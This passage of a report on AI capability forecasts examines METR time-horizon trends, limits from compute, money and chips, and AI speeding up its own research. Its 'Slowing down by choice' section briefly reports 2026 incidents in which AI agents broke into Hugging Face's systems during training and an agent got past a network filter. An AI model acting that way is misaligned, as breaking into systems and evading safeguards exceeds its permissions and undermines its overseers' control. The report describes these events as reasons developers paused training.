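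The logistic curve's better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because that curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. In minutes, the early models barely affect the fit. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of three minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 90, but would add only about 9 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would add about 300. The last few models therefore determine where the curve turns. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason.

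They also have a theory of why growth would level off. They treat an AI model's ability as two S-curves multiplied together, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers have added since late 2024. Multiplying several S-curves that start one after another can produce what looks like steady exponential growth, because a new technology takes off as an old one levels off. They prove that in a simplified version with evenly spaced S-curves, growth continues until the last technology reaches its midpoint and then flattens out. When they fitted the two-curve model, the midpoint was November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted model's projection stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then levels off.

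On this view, the exponential can continue only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time. This framing is useful, but it doesn't favour a plateau. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. If they keep coming at the same rate, the exponential is the right extrapolation, even though each individual technology levels off.

Ge and colleagues say their aim is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their position is also closer to METR's than they suggest. They write that METR ruled out a plateau because its own logistic fit placed the inflection point in the distant future. The current version of METR's paper makes no such claim. It says that without any sign of the trend levelling off, it is "essentially impossible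 to predict when or if it will plateau".

Newer models soon passed the fitted ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which was June 2025 in this fit. In METR's data at the time, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July, so the curve was at roughly 100 minutes in June and its ceiling was a little over three hours. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. It published this result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. This result alone could have been noise, since its confidence interval started at 110 minutes.

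Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the ceiling, because its horizon of 12 hours is more than three times as long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and even the low end is above the ceiling, although METR had by then revised its tasks, which lengthened some horizons. The model with two technologies did little better. Its forecast followed METR's line until July 2026, when that line was at about four hours, but Opus 4.6 had already reached three times that length in February.

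*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

These results refute the ceiling of about three hours, but a higher ceiling is still possible. The same curve fitted to the newer data would flatten later and at a higher level, and it might again fit well. The point about fragility also still holds, because the logistic was the best of the curves the paper compared, by the paper's own measure, and new models exceeded its forecast within months.

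### Curves that bend upward

A curve can also be too low because growth speeds up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, allows for this in its timelines model, where each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last. An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

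4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, compared with only ten if the doubling time stayed at four months.

Starting from 12 hours, this curve reaches a working month after 13 months, compared with 15 for the exponential, a working year after 22 months instead of 30, and 80,000 hours, roughly a whole career, after 30 months instead of 51. The early part of the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. After three doublings it is only five weeks ahead, while a factor-of-two error in a single horizon shifts the timing by four months.

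Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at a given success rate, has an infinite horizon, because no task is long enough to bring it below that rate. This holds even if the AI is no more capable than those experts. If developers ever build such a system, its horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. This doesn't tell us when, since the horizon could follow a straight line on the logarithmic scale for another ten years and shoot up only at the end.

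The 10% rule also cannot hold all the way, because the fiftieth doubling would take less than a day and no company releases models that often. In practice the horizon would jump from a large finite value to an unmeasurable one between two releases. Other curves bend upward without ever becoming infinite, such as a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues decided against this curve because, with twelve models, an extra parameter was more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. They did try a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date, but it fitted the data up to early 2025 poorly.

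The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days get shorter as the starting date gets later. This pattern fits an accelerating curve and a single change of pace around 2024, with a steeper straight line afterwards, equally well. Two years into the illustration, the accelerating curve has gone through almost nine doublings and the straight line through six, so the horizon on the accelerating curve is about 6.5 times as long.

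METR's tests should detect a gap that large if they can measure the newest models well enough, but these have so far been the hardest to measure. Lee's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress, and he concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In a January note on the limits of the measure (METR 2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

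An undetected ceiling would make the straight line too high, and undetected acceleration would make it too low. The fit is consistent with either, so it doesn't justify calling the line an upper bound or a floor.

### The same history on different scales

Whether progress looks steady, explosive or exhausted also depends on what the vertical axis shows. Suppose the horizon starts at 30 minutes and doubles every four months, and success falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's 2025 data, where the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR's formula then gives the success rate on a task that takes a person eight hours.

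| Months from the start | Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 0 | 8% |
| 8 | 2 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 6 | 77% |
| 32 | 128 hours | 8 | 92% |

All three columns describe the same models. The horizon in hours grows explosively, with most of the increase in the last eight months. The number of doublings rises at a constant rate. The success rate follows an S-curve that rises fastest in the middle and gains only 15 points in the last step. Someone who reads the data correctly could therefore report that AI is running into diminishing returns, based on the success rate, or that its growth is explosive, based on the hours.

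Converting a forecast from one scale to another does not change its probability, so a median or upper bound on one scale is still one on the other. If there is a 10% chance that the horizon will exceed 128 hours, there is also a 10% chance that success on eight-hour tasks will exceed 92%, provided the slope stays the same. But a line that is straight on one scale is curved on the others, so a forecaster who extends a straight line makes an assumption by choosing the axis. That assumption is hard to judge when the axis is the logarithm of the horizon.

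Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the logarithm of human completion time is a good measure of a task's difficulty for AI. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, while outside this range difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

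If models' underlying ability improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. Leading models were in that range for much of 2023 and 2024. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, had one of about 5. A fit that starts in either year includes some of this faster growth and will overstate future growth to that extent.

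However, the easy stretch cannot explain the whole speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, a doubling about every 112 days. That is slower than METR's 89 days for the period since 2024, but much faster than the 196 days for the full record.

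## Whether compute, money and algorithms can keep growing as before

A fitted curve can't show whether a slowdown is coming, so the case for one has to rest on what drives AI progress. Developers have trained each generation of models with far more computation ("compute"), far more money and better algorithms. If these inputs grow more slowly in future, AI capabilities will probably fall below the trend line. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound for this reason, which is the main one anyone gives.

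### What effective compute consists of

Effective compute is the computation used in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a developer that adopts it triples its effective compute without buying more chips. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. They warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

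The largest training runs have grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, their cost rises 3.5-fold a year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which matches Epoch's separate estimate of fivefold annual growth since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold).

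| Input | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Share of total growth (nearest 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 20.9 months | 15% |
| Spending on the largest runs | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 45% |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 7.6 months | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6 times | 3.0 months | 100% |

The shares are shares of the logarithm, because the inputs multiply.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the three. Researchers rarely observe it directly and usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute growth doesn't explain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months for language models and about every year across AI tasks generally. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of sixfold a year. The discussion of a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic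 progress might actually be 60 per year*, includes figures of 16- to 26-fold for some capability levels. Even a range of two- to sixfold implies that effective compute grows 10- to 31-fold a year. Spending accounts for more than half of that growth at the low end and little more than a third at the high end, so people who disagree about algorithms will also disagree about how much a shortage of money would matter.

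### What a line over time leaves out

A trend fitted to release dates uses the date as a proxy for compute, money and algorithms. This works while all three grow at steady rates. If one of them slows, extrapolating the trend becomes unreliable because the date doesn't reflect the slowdown.

Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

capability = a + k × log₁₀(effective compute)

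The logarithm turns the product of the inputs into a sum, so each input contributes separately. Epoch's capability index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If effective compute grew 15.6-fold a year over that time, k is about 11.7 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In the table, "halves" means that an input takes twice as long to double. Spending, for example, would grow 1.87-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

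| What happens to the inputs | Effective compute in a year | ECI points a year | Time to gain 56 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continue as before | 15.6 times | 14.0 | 4.0 years |
| Growth of spending halves | 8.4 times | 10.8 | 5.2 years |
| Growth of spending and of algorithms halves | 4.8 times | 8.0 | 7.0 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 7.6 | 7.3 years |

Halving the growth of the largest input slows progress by less than a quarter. Even if spending stopped growing, more than half of the progress would remain, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The third row shows how much this result depends on that assumption. If algorithms improve only because developers keep adding compute, a shortage of money slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

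### Compute as the driver of algorithmic progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume exactly this dependence and work out what follows for METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute developers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

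Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stays constant, A keeps rising and the growth rate fades. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithms then improve at a steady pace only because experiments keep getting bigger. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's compute. The result is a simple proportion:

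growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the horizon halves too.

The proportion requires c to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the roughly constant growth rates of both horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025. They also checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how well the amount of training data suited each model's size. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The line bends slightly at the top, most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the researchers do not consider the evidence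 decisive.

For future compute they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as simple extrapolation predicts, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than predicted. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. If the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation predicts, instead of two.

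Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes researchers as an input to research. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. That calculation covers human staff only, and they state that their model rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, disputes that assumption.

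A bigger problem for the model is that the proportion between compute growth and horizon growth has already failed once. METR's horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the full record. According to the model, compute growth should have risen from fivefold a year to about 25-fold. Epoch's estimate stays at fivefold throughout, and METR found that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Something outside the model sped up horizon growth, and it could speed it up again or slow it down.

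The four-year delay also depends on starting from the slow trend. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 to 131 days, they reach one month during 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown doesn't delay that milestone.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Compute may also matter because many algorithmic improvements help much only in very large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed. Combined, the improvements made training less than 10 times more efficient. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100 times.

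Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one word after another, with the transformer, on which today's language models are built. They tested both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the advantage of an early transformer is about 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies this advantage by 3.7 at that scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for. Their total gain of 3,360-fold is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate.

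The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage over the older LSTM kept growing because developers kept building larger models. This would look like steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything in those years. In an extreme case described by Gundlach and colleagues, developers train a series of transformers, all of the same modern type, with ever more compute. Their algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

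If this account is right, part of the 40% that the first table credits to algorithms belongs to compute, and that part of the progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but in their model developers need compute to discover better algorithms, whereas in this study they need it to benefit from algorithms they already have. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote this study, therefore has evidence for his view that progress depends mostly on compute.

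The evidence is limited, though. The experiments used models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the large factors come from extrapolating the results to training runs thousands of times bigger. Few researchers have tried to optimize large LSTMs, so the real gap may be smaller. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another interpretation of the result, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute became scarce, they would presumably start looking for improvements that work at a fixed scale. How many they would find is unknown, and we can't infer it from a period of rapid growth.

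### A one-off shift to reinforcement learning

The speed-up since 2024 coincides with the spread of reasoning models and the reinforcement learning behind them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that most of this gain was cheap for a reason that cannot recur.

Ord compares two ways of spending more compute on a reasoning model. A developer can do more reinforcement learning during training, or let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it, which is called inference scaling. OpenAI published charts of both for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. The success rate rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone takes a 10,000-fold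 increase. Ord found a similar slope for OpenAI's next model, o3, whose success rate rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Developers could make such increases because they started from almost nothing. They first train a model on large amounts of text (pre-training) and then add reinforcement learning. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step. Ord estimates that each step yields roughly the same gain in performance.

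| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The early steps cost almost nothing, but the later ones cost almost as much as any other tenfold increase in compute. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought other leading developers were probably not far behind. He expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before this kind of cheap scaling ended. After that, he estimated, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which is infeasible. The remaining way to improve models would be to let them think for longer, which a company has to pay for every time a customer uses the model.

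Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that Ord overstates both costs. The price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model had to output 43 million tokens (pieces of text) in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might therefore cost $500 two years later. Falling prices help users who can wait, but they do little to lower the high initial price of using the newest model, which is the price that matters for a trend in leading models.

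Epoch's objection about training is stronger. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that omitted most of the numbers. In one much smaller-scale study, a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make this part of training efficient while it was so cheap, so later models may get considerably more from the same compute.

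Ord's argument implies that progress should begin to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, which he estimates would happen around 2026. The ECI has not shown a slowdown so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described the index as rising linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An average over two years could hide a slowdown in the last few months, but the gains have continued beyond the first increases in reinforcement learning, which took little compute.

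Even if he is right, progress would slow to the older pace, not stop. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doubling only every seven months would still bring AI to month-long tasks in the spring of 2028, a year earlier than on METR's original line. The one-off shift is therefore a reason to treat the steep line since 2024 as an upper bound, but not to treat the seven-month line as one.

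Developers turned to reinforcement learning when, as Ord himself says, gains from pre-training had stalled. Ge and colleagues asked whether another replacement will arrive in time. The record since 2019 contains only one clear case, which is too few to estimate how often replacements arrive.

### Money for the next few years

A shortage of money is unlikely to slow the leading developers before the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Since chips also improved, its compute roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's research list, *AI scaling*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute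 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, at fourfold a year.

Much of this money comes from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of that debt. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and asked 8.5% for the rest. The companies involved want to finance over 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but this holds only as long as lenders expect revenue to keep growing.

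The leading developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The world's compute may not keep tripling, since the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold jump in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

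Once the developers run out of room, fourfold annual growth in compute would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) expects that spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of current world output. Well before then, either growth in compute slows or AI makes the economy grow much faster than it ever has. The spending is already straining company finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

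AI developers need the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Epoch estimates that the supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) says that even record investment is not buying enough compute to meet demand. A developer that can sell all its capacity may give less of it to training and experiments, which could slow progress even if total compute keeps growing on trend.

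### Chips, power and time

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimates that by 2030 manufacturers could supply enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from July 2025, it would reach the bottom of that range in late 2028, the main estimate in early 2030 and the top in spring 2031. Chip supply alone is therefore no reason to expect a slowdown in 2027, though it probably is a reason to expect one in the early 2030s.

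AI chips also need fast memory, which only a handful of companies make. A memory shortage would limit the supply of finished AI chips even if processor factories had spare capacity. New memory plants take years to build, so a shortage could last for some time, though high prices would give manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

A shortage of training text could also limit growth. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, calculates that a large model of a now common type, trained in 2026, would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, more than a large public archive of the web contains. Developers can repeat the same text up to about five times with little loss in performance, or use images, video and model-generated data.

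Power and construction limit how quickly money turns into compute. AI data centres already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates two to three years for a very large power plant, two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory, and four to five years for a new one. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model, so investors who want to see the returns on one step before they pay for the next have to wait longer each time. On these assumptions, a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035, rather than in 2030, as the trend implies.

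The delays could be shorter. xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, and Epoch acknowledges that a tenfold increase may add only four months. The essay also predicted that growth would slow soon, based on OpenAI's spending, which was then rising about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026 Epoch estimated the rate at threefold, so investors had evidently not waited to see the returns on each step.

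The limit on the length of training runs is smaller but could take effect sooner. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This source of growth could end after 2027, though developers could make up for it by using more chips at once.

### Slowing down by choice

In 2026 some developers slowed down although they had the money and the chips to continue. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter during training. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning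 for several weeks.

A pause sets the trend back once, whereas a shortage of compute puts it further behind every year. If horizons double every four months, two weeks without progress leave the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been, and six months without progress at every leading developer would leave it 65% shorter. In both cases the horizon then grows at its old rate. A pause at one company barely moves the trend if a competitor is about to release an equally good model. Developers also keep adding chips during a pause, so they may make up some of the lost time. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the same quarter as its suspension.

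The pauses of 2026 were too short to change a multi-year trend. They do show that developers will sometimes stop for safety reasons, which forecasters who consider only money and chips ignore. A long industry-wide pause, whether agreed or imposed by law, could affect the trend in any year, including 2027.

### Which limits bind by which year

| Limit | When it could begin to slow progress |
|---|---|
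| End of cheap increases in reinforcement learning | From 2026, though the ECI showed no slowdown by November of that year |
| Longest practical training run | After 2027 |
| OpenAI's spending plans of 2025 | About 2028 |
| Leading developers' share of the world's compute | Around 2028 to 2031 |
| Supply of chips for a single training run | Late 2028 to 2031 |
| Investment compared with the world economy | Around 2030, unless AI speeds up economic growth |
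| Time needed to build power plants and chip factories | Gradually, adding up to five years by 2035 |

Most of these dates fall between 2028 and 2031, so the same evidence supports very different conclusions for different target years. Suppose horizons double every four months until the end of 2028. The growth rate of compute then halves and, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. At the end of 2027, AI is still on the trend line. By the end of 2030, the horizon has doubled three times in two years instead of six, so it is an eighth of its trend value. By the end of 2035, it is 10.5 doublings below the trend, a factor of more than 1,400.

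For 2027, most of the money is committed and the data centres are under construction. A forecaster who calls the trend line a 90% upper bound for that year has to assume that reinforcement learning will stop being cheap or that there will be a long pause, and neither looks close to 80% likely. For 2035, she can reasonably be 80% confident that compute will grow more slowly than it does now, because keeping up the current pace would take a large part of world output. To call the trend line an upper bound for 2035, she would also have to show that AI systems won't make up for the slower growth in compute by speeding up research.

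## Whether AI speeds up its own development

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the extra speed probably came from the company's own AI. If METR is right and the speedup continues, AI capabilities may not fall below the trend line, even with the compute shortage that looks likely around 2030.

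Research feedback is the effect AI systems have on how fast people, and perhaps later the systems themselves, develop better AI. It is the main argument against calling a trend line an upper bound.

### A steeper line or a curve

If AI speeds up its own development, it can raise the rate of progress once, which gives a steeper straight line. Or it can keep raising the rate, because each better model speeds up work on the next, which gives an upward curve. The table starts from Epoch's rate of 14 points a year on its capability index. In the last column, the rate doubles at the start and then doubles again over each following year.

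| Time from the start | Old rate | Rate doubles once | Rate keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 17 points |
| 1 year | 14 points | 28 points | 40 points |
| 2 years | 28 points | 56 points | 121 points |
| 3 years | 42 points | 84 points | 283 points |

After six months the steeper line and the curve differ by only three points, too little to tell them apart with a few new models. After three years they differ by 200 points. A forecaster who sees an acceleration therefore has to choose between them long before she can tell from the scores which is right.

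Progress can also accelerate without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and checked how well each trend predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which could have sped up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

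### When feedback sustains itself

The model of algorithmic progress from Whitfill and colleagues needs one more term to include feedback:

growth rate of A ∝ X × A^(f − β)

A is again the multiplier from better algorithms, and X is the research input from human staff and experiments. Each doubling of A makes the next improvement 2^β times harder to find, but it also gives researchers better AI, which multiplies their output by 2^f.

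Suppose first that X stays constant. If f is smaller than β, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. If the two are equal, doublings continue at the same pace. If f is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, without any extra staff or chips. So feedback keeps speeding up progress only if each gain in AI raises research output by more than it makes new ideas harder to find. If f is only 0.15 above β, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the earlier illustration where infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

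X grows because companies hire people and buy chips. If X grows at a steady rate x and f is below β, the growth rate of algorithms settles at x / (β − f). Without feedback, it would be x / β.

| Feedback as a share of the threshold (f / β) | Long-run growth of algorithms compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time |
| One third | 1.5 times |
| One half | 2 times |
| Two thirds | 3 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times |
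| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

Feedback at half the threshold therefore permanently doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, but progress still follows a straight line. If AI has doubled the pace, that doesn't establish that the pace will keep rising. However, feedback can strengthen if AI takes over more of the research, or weaken if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

AI building better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

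In a second loop, better models earn more revenue, which developers spend on chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. The loop works only as long as developers can find chips and power to buy.

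### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily judge whether AI is speeding up research, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online summary, they did the work of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

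They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, training compute, headcounts, records of how much code the company and some of its research teams produced, and the company's own analyses of its progress. The three unreleased models that mattered most finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

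METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress is at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

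METR's staff had not expected a clear acceleration. Ideas become harder to find and progress depends on compute, so they thought some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. They are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR thought a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

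METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be running at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Most of AI's contribution comes from people who use it as an assistant. Working alone, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

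METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that could stop the acceleration during the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this assessment, which changed several times as more detailed information came in.

### How solid the doubling is

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but without the evidence the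 public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself says is ideal.

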